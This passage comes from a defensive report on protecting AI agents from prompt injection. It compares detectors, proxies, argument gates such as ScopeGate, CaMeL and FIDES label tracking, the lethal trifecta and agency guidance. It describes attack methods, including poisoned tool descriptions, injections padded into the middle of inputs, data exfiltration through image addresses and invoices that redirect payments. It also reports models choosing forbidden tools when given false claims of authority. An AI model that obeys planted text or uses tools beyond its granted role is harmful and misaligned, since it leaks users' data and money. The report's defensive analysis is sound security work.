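If the proxy in the illustration blocks every flagged result, it stops 950 injections and withholds 9,990 harmless results. An agent often needs several results to finish a task. If each task needs five results and errors are independent, about one harmless task in 20 would lose at least one result.

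If the proxy only sends alerts, the agent can keep working, but an attack may succeed before anyone reads the alert. Reviewing 10,940 alerts at two minutes each would take about 365 hours. If ten out of eleven alerts are false, people will probably start dismissing them, and a quarantine that users can release themselves has the same problem.

A flag can instead trigger a slower second check. If that check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 900 injections and 100 harmless results would remain flagged, so 90% of the alerts would be real. In practice, the two checks will often make the same mistakes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) notes that a probe may learn to respond to irrelevant features, such as how much text the agent has just read. Each false alarm this causes means running the slower check again.

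### Exact checks and judgements about meaning

A proxy can check whether a tool's description has changed by comparing the text exactly. An attacker can't influence the result with clever wording, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the words mean.

Pinning can therefore prevent a changed description from reaching the model without approval, but only if all the traffic passes through the proxy and the proxy compares the complete text. It does not detect changes in how the tool behaves, since the server's operator can change the tool's code without changing the description.

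Other exact checks can also help. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, refuses to register two tools with the same name, although its developers hadn't designed this check as a defence against poisoned descriptions. Fourteen of the 45 scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name, so the framework blocked them before the model was involved. Its attack success rate was 16.6%, compared with 22.9% across all the set-ups.

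There is no such test for whether a text is a malicious instruction. "Use read_text_file instead" is an instruction that the agent should usually follow. As in the GitHub case, the right answer depends on what the user wants. A classifier estimates the answer from examples, and its measured error rate applies to texts like the ones it was tested on. Attackers can choose texts unlike those, so even a perfect test score doesn't guarantee that the classifier will catch the next injection.

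Semantic checks can also fail for ordinary engineering reasons. By default, *CAITLYN* lets content through if a check fails or takes too long, which keeps agents working but may expose them to injections. It also shortens very large inputs by keeping only the beginning and end. An attacker who knew this could hide an injection in the middle, much as padding hid text from agentgateway's policy.

### The NSA's assessment and the defenders' reply

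In May 2026 the NSA wrote that MCP-aware security proxies "remain limited and are still maturing". It said they might offer partial protection but advised caution, especially with sensitive data. One reason for caution is that a proxy that inspects all traffic also holds it in plain text, so a company that installs one has another system to secure.

Coverage is also patchy. *MCP-38* (2026) lists 38 types of threat to MCP systems, and none of the five scanners and proxies it compares covers more than four. Judging specialised tools individually is somewhat unfair, since a company can combine them, but all five together would still cover only ten of the 38.

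Defenders of inspection reply that partial protection is still worth having if other layers cover the gaps. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which presents its own detector, argues that a detector estimates whether an attacker has planted something in the model's context, while permission rules limit what a hijacked model can do. Liu likewise recommends using detectors as a filter alongside other defences, not as a replacement for them.

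How much a detector adds depends partly on the model behind it. With a model like Nova Pro, which failed in about half of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs, even a mediocre detector could prevent many attacks. With Claude Fable 5, there were few successful attacks left to prevent, but false alarms would interrupt just as much legitimate work. The model and the detector may also miss the same attacks, as may have happened with Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's probes, so a company has to test them together rather than multiply their separate failure rates.

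## The case for enforcing rules outside the model

Detectors and models trained to resist injection both let some attacks through, and an attacker can keep rewriting an injection until it works. Developers can instead design an agent on the assumption that an injection has succeeded and the model will write whatever tool call the attacker wants. Ordinary code between the model and the tools then decides whether to run the call.

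A rule enforced in code outside the model applies the same way however the attacker words the injection. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks would get a failing grade in application security, because attackers look for the other 1%. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, points out that the same rule blocks a bad tool call whether it comes from a poisoned document or from a backdoor hidden in the model's weights. Nobody can yet reliably detect such backdoors.

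*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether the software surrounding the model would block an attacker's tool call. The researchers inserted the call directly into the agent's loop instead of trying to fool the model into making it.

A rule can deal with identical requests either by forbidding them for everyone or by using a record of where each request's parts came from. Each design below takes one of these approaches, and the difference shows up in a common kind of fraud.

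Suppose the manager asks the assistant to pay an invoice from a regular supplier, but an attacker has broken into the supplier's email and changed the bank account number on the invoice. Nothing in the invoice looks like an instruction, and the assistant has to read the account number to do its job, so a model that ignored every planted instruction might still pay the attacker.

### Limiting tools by role

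The simplest rule decides which tools an agent may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) enforces this rule with an MCP proxy that uses attribute-based access control. Each tool has a tag, such as "payments" or "analytics". Each agent presents a signed token stating its role, and a policy file lists the tags that each role may use. When the agent requests the tool list, the proxy returns only the permitted tools. It checks again when a call arrives, so a tool name that the model invented or copied from an injection doesn't work.

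Many developers instead write the restriction into the model's instructions. Uppala compared the two methods on 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. The registry held 507 tools, and the model saw 71 to 182 of them at once unless the proxy removed some. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

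| Model | No restriction | Written list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked especially well on Haiku 4.5. It chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without the list and in 22% with it.

The comparison is slightly biased against the written list, because Uppala required the models to call a tool, so they couldn't decline. In a separate test that let them decline, the models had the list and received ordinary requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. Haiku 4.5 called no tool 99% of the time, but Llama did so only 13% of the time. All three models are small or inexpensive, so a current leading model would probably follow the list more often.

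The zeros in the last column follow from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't in its list. They hold for any model as long as every call goes through the proxy, nobody has stolen the key that signs the role tokens, and the tags are correct. Tags can be wrong for ordinary reasons. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file-writing tool that also makes undisclosed transfers of usage data.

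On a single machine, the proxy added a median of 1.5 milliseconds to requests for the tool list, and 4.4 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. It also saves tokens; Uppala estimates that a written list for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens to every request. Compared with the written list, the proxy raised Llama's success on permitted tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy never refused a permitted call, so Uppala attributes these differences to how the models reacted to seeing a different set of tools.

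A role filter doesn't help with the altered invoice, because an agent that pays invoices needs the payment tool and the filter doesn't check who receives the money.

### Checking the arguments of each call

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between exposing a tool to an agent and authorising a particular call with particular values. An agent may have a legitimate tool for issuing refunds, but that doesn't mean it may refund $9,000 to an unknown account.

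The paper audits the public source code of three widely used packages to see whether they make this second decision. LangChain and its companion LangGraph look up the tool the model named, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. The Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe, so its mistakes could cost the most. It lets a developer choose the permitted actions and restrict the access key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplies.

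By default, none of the three blocks calls whose values aren't on an approved list. Developers can add such a check to any of them, and Stripe's remote service may perform further checks that the audit didn't cover. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which examined agents that pass work to one another, independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph.

Mellafe Zuvic then built ScopeGate, a program that examines each call in five stages:

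1. Scope: the tool must appear in the policy.
2. Authorisation: arguments such as the destination account must be on an approved list.
3. Money: the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: a call that changes something must come with a trusted key that identifies the operation, so that the receiving service can recognise a repeat.
5. Default deny: the gate refuses any call that hasn't passed every stage, including one that causes an error.

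If a call names tool *n* with arguments *a*, the main conditions are

*n* ∈ *T*, *a*ₖ ∈ *A*ₖ for every restricted argument *k*, and 0 ≤ amount ≤ *M*

where *T*, *A*ₖ and *M* come from the operator's configuration. No model output may contribute to them, even indirectly. If a model could add accounts to *A*ₖ, an injection that changed the payment could also approve the new account.

In the main demonstration, a simulated hijacked model tried to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain's normal code made the change, but ScopeGate refused the identical call because the account wasn't on the list. ScopeGate also refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, which used tricks such as lookalike characters and malformed numbers. An attacking model, GLM-5.2, then had 40 rounds to adapt to the gate's stated reasons for refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and none got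 through.

The prepared tests did find a fault in an earlier version of the gate. That version checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. This comparison is false for the special value "not a number", so the gate let it pass. The corrected version requires the amount to be within the allowed range, the form of rule that agentgateway's documentation recommends.

ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-refusal rate of about a quarter. The comparisons themselves should add almost no delay, as with the similar policy gate that Hossain and colleagues tested.

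Cheaper models would benefit most from external enforcement. In a separate test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic presented the attack as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it.

ScopeGate would stop the altered invoice, since the thief's account isn't on the list of suppliers' accounts. It would also block payments to a supplier that really had changed banks until somebody updated the list, and that person might rely on a forged letter. ScopeGate guarantees that no payment goes to an unlisted account or exceeds the ceiling, but not that the company owes the money. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses an AgentDojo task in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A list of approved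 payees stops that payment, but not an injection that makes the agent pay an approved biller twice.

### Rules about plans and circumstances

Checking tool calls against the task can catch some of the remaining cases. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) represents a task as a graph of steps. The software permits a tool only if it belongs to a step whose earlier steps are complete, and then checks the arguments against that step's limits. No model takes part in this check. If the graph contained only one payment step, the agent could not make a second payment. However, someone or something has to draw up the graph correctly.

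Many business rules also depend on several facts at once. An airline might allow a cancellation within 24 hours of booking, or later for some fares, or when the airline itself cancelled the flight. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, translated rules like these into logic. Before each call, a program called Z3 checks whether the policy *P*, the known facts *F* and permission for the call *c* can all be true together:

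allow *c* if *P* ∧ *F* ∧ permitted(*c*) is satisfiable

If they contradict each other, the software blocks the call and gives the agent the conflicting rules so it can revise its plan. It allows up to three revisions before returning to the user.

Z3 is reliable, but the translation is often unreliable. One automatically generated version allowed a customer to cancel within 24 hours but didn't forbid other cancellations, so the solver found no contradiction in a late cancellation and allowed it. A person reading the original sentence would have understood the prohibition. The researchers tried four translation methods and eventually reviewed and corrected the rules by hand, partly by running the benchmark and fixing what failed.

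They tested the result on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. With the solver, the share of invalid calls among those that changed data fell from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct changes. Overall task success was similar with and without the solver, but more consistent with it. When the agent had to succeed in four consecutive runs instead of one, the success rate fell by 26% with the solver and by 40% without it.

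These were ordinary mistakes, and a deliberate attacker might do better. The system uses another model, GPT-4o, to extract the facts *F* from the conversation, so text in the conversation could mislead the check, which ScopeGate's design forbids. For invoices, the facts would have to come from the company's own records. A rule could then require a matching purchase order, the agreed amount and no earlier payment, which would catch an inflated bill as well as a changed account. The guarantee covers only rules that someone has written down completely.

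### CaMeL, step by step

Role filters and argument checks examine what a call contains, while data-flow control tracks where those contents came from. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023 and which divides the agent's work between two models. A quarantined model with no access to tools reads the untrusted text. A privileged model, which can use tools, never reads that text and refers to the results only by name, without seeing their contents.

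In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, in work from Google DeepMind, found a gap in this pattern. The quarantined model can still return a false answer. If the privileged model asks it for Bob's email address, an injection can make it supply the attacker's, and the document goes to the wrong person. They proposed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close the gap. Applied to the manager's invoice, it would work like this:

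1. The planning model receives the manager's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the invoice, extracts the account number and amount, and makes one payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the invoice and labels the text as coming from outside the company.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the account number in a fixed format.
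4. The interpreter stores the number in a variable. Because the number came from the invoice, the variable inherits the invoice's label. The planning model never sees it.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks the policy, which requires the account to come from a trusted source. This one doesn't, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the manager.

If the manager had typed the same account number into the request, the payment call would have been identical, but the number would have carried a trusted label and the payment would have gone through. The plan could also have looked up the account in the company's supplier records and ignored the number on the invoice.

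An injection in the invoice can't add a step because the program exists before anyone reads the invoice. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that an injection can't add a call under the dual-LLM pattern. It can still change the contents of a planned call. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) makes the same point with calendar data, where planted text can alter an email the agent was going to send anyway. CaMeL's labels limit that damage for the arguments the policy covers.

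The table applies each kind of rule to some other changes an attacker could make to the invoice.

| Change to the invoice | Role filter | Argument check | CaMeL-style plan and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to export customer records | Blocked if the export tool is hidden | Blocked if the policy omits the tool | No effect on the planned steps |
| A higher amount | Paid | Paid up to the ceiling | Paid unless the amount must be trusted |
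| An instruction to pay the supplier twice | Paid twice | Possibly paid twice | Paid once if the plan has one payment |
| A false description of the work | Paid | Paid | Paid if the policy doesn't cover it |

It is hard to write a policy for the amount. Requiring it to come from a trusted source would block every invoice that the company couldn't match with its own records, but without that requirement the sender could set the amount.

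### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible version developed by Microsoft researchers. Information-flow control is an older computer security technique that labels data and keeps those labels attached as programs combine it. The researchers' system, FIDES, labels each item for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (who may read it).

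When the agent combines two items, the result takes the stricter label. Anything derived from an untrusted item is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

Each tool has a maximum label for the decision to call it and for each argument. If ℓ is the label on the decision, ℓᵢ is the label on argument *i* and π gives the corresponding limits, the software runs the call only when

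ℓ ⊑ π_tool and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument *i*

where ⊑ means "no more restricted than". A payment tool might require a trusted decision and a trusted account but accept an untrusted description.

CaMeL writes its plan at the start, while FIDES lets the model plan as it goes and hides untrusted results in variables. The planning model can query the quarantined model about a variable, or open it and read the text. Opening it marks the whole context as untrusted, and the software then blocks sensitive tools. A narrow query carries less risk, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, with only yes or no accepted. An attacker can make that answer false but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the agent continue.

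Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' tasks without the policy. With it, neither that agent nor FIDES carried out any. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded a few successes, but when the researchers checked them, they found blocked attempts, actions the policy permitted and harmless changes to text. The attacks were fixed in advance, which matters less here than for a detector because the rules depend on labels, not wording.

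The cost was high. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 50% of tasks on average across the four groups, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The rest of the loss came from the rules working as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which it can't do without letting the file influence a payment.

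### Carrying labels through proxies

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers have to label their own data sources, and the software treats any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. That is a dangerous default for a security control, and Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse it. Once untrusted text enters the context, the software treats everything that follows as untrusted unless the developer removes that text.

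Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes how MCP's metadata fields can carry labels. GitHub's MCP server can now attach these labels to its results, marking issues and files from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds can't post to a public repository without approval, which would have stopped the Pac-Man attack. The developer could still work across several private repositories, which Invariant Labs' proposed one-repository rule would not allow. For servers that don't supply labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that adds them, but an operator has to write a labelling function for each tool and write or choose a policy. Support in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent is experimental and doesn't cover every tool.

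A cruder gateway may be easier to run. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes one that labels whole tools instead of individual pieces of data and uses only two levels of confidentiality. In a case study, the gateway blocks the GitHub attack when the agent moves from a public issue to a private repository. The thesis gives no measured rates, and a single label works badly for a tool that can read both public and private repositories. The gateway also tracks confidentiality by MCP session, and the July 2026 revision of the protocol removed sessions.

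### How far the guarantees reach

Information-flow control offers a more precise guarantee than most defences. Its formal version, noninterference, compares two runs that have the same trusted inputs and differ only in untrusted text. If both finish, the trusted actions should have the same probabilities in each, so an attacker who controls the untrusted text has no influence over those actions.

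CaMeL doesn't fully achieve this. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that its interpreter can miss information revealed when a program skips a step. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the change happens, so an unchanged variable stays public and the program may send it to anyone. CaMeL also retries after a failure, which can leak more because each refusal may reveal one bit of a secret. A planner that has read only the manager's request is unlikely to write such a program by accident, but a guarantee shouldn't depend on that.

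The plan can also give control back to the attacker. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, but untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches the program takes. If the plan pays urgent invoices immediately and sends others for review, an attacker can avoid review by writing "urgent" on an invoice. Garby and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they ran CaMeL without its policies. The planner was told to follow a file's instructions precisely, and it wrote a program that could call any tool the file named.

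*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that an outsider who can see the arguments of blocked calls may learn private information from them. An operator who copies full error messages into a shared log could therefore leak the data that the rule was protecting. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is safe.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved noninterference for every program written in it. The machine-checked proof covers the interpreter that actually calls the model. Their agent, Randori, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus and MiMo-v2.5 as the models. In about two-thirds of the runs, the plan contained no call that could have carried out the attack, so only the other 423 were a real test of the agent's resistance.

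Both failures were versions of the altered invoice. The user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner could do the task only by writing an "endorse" command, which declares untrusted data trusted. Without that command, Randori blocked the attack but also blocked the user's legitimate payments of this kind. CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop. Label tracking cannot establish whether the invoice is genuine, because the user has told the agent to act on it.

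### The cost in finished work

Newer systems lose less than FIDES did with GPT-4o, but the results vary widely. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks. With its policies on, it blocked every attack and completed 18 of 48 task runs, or 37.5%. Randori completed roughly twice as many, about the same as CaMeL without its policies. Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policies on comes largely from endorsement, which also let the two attacks through.

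The choice of policy matters as much as the software. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on the same AgentDojo agent, which used GPT-4o and a defence built into the benchmark. The agent completed 83.7% of tasks with the built-in defence alone, 62.5% with a provenance-based policy added, and 33.2% with FIDES's policy instead. A carelessly written policy could halve an agent's usefulness without making it any safer.

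Agents that fix their plan in advance have more difficulty with long conversations. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks develop over several turns. The paper's own system, GAAP, plans in stages and completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an unprotected agent. But the researchers assumed that the user would approve every disclosure of private data, so GAAP avoids some task failures by interrupting the user for approval.

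*Bounded Agents* reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo in interactive use with Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these tests used the current leading models. Better planners should help, as o1 did for FIDES. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, GPT-5 was by far the best of nine planning models on a small set of tasks. But a better planner can't complete tasks that a policy forbids.

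Data-flow control also takes more time and tokens than a list lookup, because the agent needs another model call whenever it has to interpret hidden text. But the main model reads less, and the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper. Willison adds that the quarantined model could run on the user's computer, which would keep private documents away from the main model's provider.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison makes these defences look worse than they are. Researchers count a task as failed if a rule blocks it, but let the unprotected agent do whatever it likes. Few companies would allow that with payments. They would have a person approve each consequential action, and those approvals are a cost too. The authors therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals:

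TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with no more than *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

Unprotected agents are usually scored by TCR@∞ and protected agents by TCR@0. When the researchers counted approvals for both, even basic labels cut the number needed on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5, without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, has access to the rules when it plans, so it can avoid steps that would break them. Compared with FIDES, it completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval and reduced the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

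Prudentia avoids some of those approvals by asking the user to endorse a document instead of each action that follows from it. The user answers one question instead of ten for an email containing ten errands, but having fewer questions may not justify the risk with the altered invoice. A manager who endorses the invoice also approves the thief's account number, whereas a request to approve the payment could at least have displayed that number separately.

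## The case for limiting what agents are connected to

The poisoned support ticket works only because the assistant has more tools than the job needs. Summarising new tickets requires only a tool that reads them. If the manager's company had left out the account and email tools for this task, the ticket's instructions could not have made the model send customer records to anyone.

A company can decide which tools to leave out before anyone sends a request. Checking calls as they arrive means writing a rule for every argument that matters, which can be hard, as with the altered invoice. If the company leaves out a tool, nobody has to write rules for it, recognise the injection or work out what the user intended.

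Fewer connections also limit the damage from a hijacked proxy, which a better-trained model can't do. The proxy can rewrite the agent's calls, but those calls can only use the tools and permissions the agent already has. The proxy can also leak any text that passes through it, so it has less to steal if the agent reads less.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simple test for which connections are dangerous together. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all of these:

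- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control
- a way to send data out

Removing an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, or its ability to send data out is enough to block the theft. An agent with no private data has nothing worth stealing, and an attacker has no way to give instructions to an agent that reads no untrusted content. A hijacked agent that can't send data out may still collect it, but the attacker never receives it.

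One tool can supply more than one part of the trifecta. An inbox contains private data, and it also contains untrusted content because anyone can send email to it. GitHub's MCP server supplied all three parts in the Pac-Man attack. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found this kind of flaw between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could be sent out. But a user who combines tools from several developers, as MCP encourages, has no vendor to do this for them.

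An agent can leak data even without an email tool. If it can load images from the web, it can put stolen text in the address of an image on the attacker's server, which receives the text when the agent requests the image. A link that the user clicks can carry data in the same way.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send data out could still delete every ticket in the queue if it had permission.

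### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's idea and extends it to harmful changes. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside

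If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent is not allowed to work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to supply another reliable check. A session means one context window, so starting with an empty context resets the count.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant that manages a user's email. The table shows the options and what the user would give up with each.

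| Properties kept | Restriction | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads email only from trusted senders | No help with mail from strangers |
| A and C | Has no access to real private data, as in a test environment | No help with the user's own inbox |
| A and B | Sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Extra work for new recipients |

An agent can also change what it is connected to during a session. It might browse the web without access to anything sensitive, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. That loss has to be permanent because the web text, including any injection, remains in the agent's context.

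The rule depends on someone correctly deciding what to trust. In the altered-invoice fraud, the email came from a regular supplier's real account, so an assistant that read email only from trusted senders would have read it. Untrusted text can also remain after a session ends. If one agent summarises a stranger's letter and saves the summary, a second agent may later treat the summary as the company's own file, and each agent would appear to follow the rule.

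Meta warns that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer. But misinformation can be serious in some jobs. An assistant that only reads medical records and answers questions has two of the properties, yet a planted sentence could make it leave an allergy out of a summary.

The rule's largest exception is for agents under human supervision, since many useful assistants need all three properties. In these cases, the rule can't protect users any better than the human approval it relies on. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background.

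### What government agencies advise

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues for designing systems around prompt injection because it may never be fully fixed. The article compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by marking the user's text as data, but a language model has no such boundary between data and instructions.

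Hardy's confused deputy was a program that somebody could repair, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not be a good use for a language model. These are reasons not to rely on the model itself, but they don't rule out systems such as CaMeL, which use ordinary code to enforce the security boundary that the model lacks. David C also recommends safeguards of that kind.

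The post also repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If *P*(*x*) is the set of things that person *x* may do, an agent working for a user and reading text by authors 1 to *n* may do only

*P*(user) ∩ *P*(author 1) ∩ … ∩ *P*(author *n*)

After reading one customer's ticket, the manager's assistant could look up that customer's account but nobody else's. Once it had read tickets from twenty customers, it could do almost nothing except write the summary, which is all the manager asked for. The rule would be much less convenient for a manager who also wanted the assistant to resolve the tickets.

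#### The joint guidance of April 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre took a stricter position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the NSA and the NCSC. The agencies advise never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether to cut back or drop a repetitive process instead of handing it to an agent.

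In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made every call.

The same document recommends that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to use agents for more than low-risk work. They advise those organisations to give agents little access at first and expand it in stages. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

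#### The NSA's data zones

A month later, the NSA gave more specific advice for MCP, recommending that organisations group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle. Tools open to the public can work with public data, such as weather reports, while organisations should separately control access to tools that handle health records, financial information or national security information. The NSA also advises caution about letting agents discover new tools while running, unless something verifies where the tools came from or whether the agent may use them.

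For private data, the NSA says to "always prefer" a local MCP server. This keeps the data away from an outside company that would otherwise run the server. But the model may still run on someone else's machines, and a hijacked agent can send the data out through another tool. Local servers also have risks, as the flaw in mcp-remote showed. The NSA therefore also recommends filtering outgoing connections to allow only specific addresses and access methods.

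This advice is more permissive than the joint guidance, which the NSA also signed. A hospital that followed the joint guidance wouldn't connect an agent to patient records, while the MCP document explains how to separate the tools that make that connection. But the NSA adds that developers must close gaps in MCP before anyone can use it confidently in security-critical settings.

The NCSC has continued to urge restraint. Greenberg reports that the agency considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the agency called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls.

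| Source | Advises against |
|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Any sensitive or higher-risk task; broad access for any agent |
| David C | Uses where the remaining risk is intolerable; privileged tools for an agent that reads strangers' emails |
| NSA | Mixing tools for public and sensitive data; remote servers for private data where a local one is possible |
| Meta | Unsupervised agents with all three properties in one session |
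| Willison | Any combination of tools that completes the trifecta |

### Limits for a hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads a patient's record and incoming letters, writes a discharge letter to the patient's family doctor, and books a follow-up appointment. The assistant would have the full trifecta, so the joint guidance would rule it out. If the hospital went ahead anyway, it could still remove most of the danger by choosing what to connect the assistant to.

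The record system can give the assistant a read-only token and then refuse every edit, whatever the model writes. But OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a read-only connector may gain the ability to write in a later update. OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them.

The token can also cover a single patient, with a new context for the next one. Imagine that the hospital has 40,000 records and that a poisoned letter hijacks the assistant once in 1,000 attempts. With access to every record, the expected number exposed per poisoned letter is

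40,000 × 0.001 = 40

With access to one record, it is 0.001. To get the same reduction from training alone, the hospital would need a model that was 40,000 times harder to hijack. An attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed, but each success exposes only one patient's record. Invariant Labs proposed an equivalent limit for coding agents after the GitHub attack, allowing them access to one repository per session.

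Separate agents can do the reading and the booking. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend distinct "Reader" and "Actuator" roles with clear boundaries between them. Here the reader sees the record and the letters but can't book anything. It fills in a form with a department from a fixed list and a number of weeks, and the second agent uses the form to book the appointment. A planted instruction could cause a booking in the wrong department, but it couldn't reach the second agent as text unless the form had a box for free-text notes.

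The discharge letter has to be free text, so the hospital needs to control where it goes. The sending tool can take the family doctor's address from the hospital's directory and accept no address from the model. The hospital should also block web searches and outside images, which could also carry data out. OpenAI similarly points out that when an agent drafts replies to customers, requiring approval before it sends one doesn't prevent a leak through another permitted route.

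Finally, the agent's credentials should expire when the job is done, so that a thief who finds an old token can't use it. Expiry doesn't protect against an attack during the job. If staff detect one, they have to both stop the agent and revoke its credentials because, as OpenAI explains, stopping a task may leave its tokens valid, and revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way.

OpenAI suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the worst outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. These limits would reduce the hospital's worst outcome from perhaps 40,000 stolen records to a wrong appointment and a misleading letter about one patient. The letter could still hurt someone, so a doctor should check it against the record.

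### Leaks without an attacker

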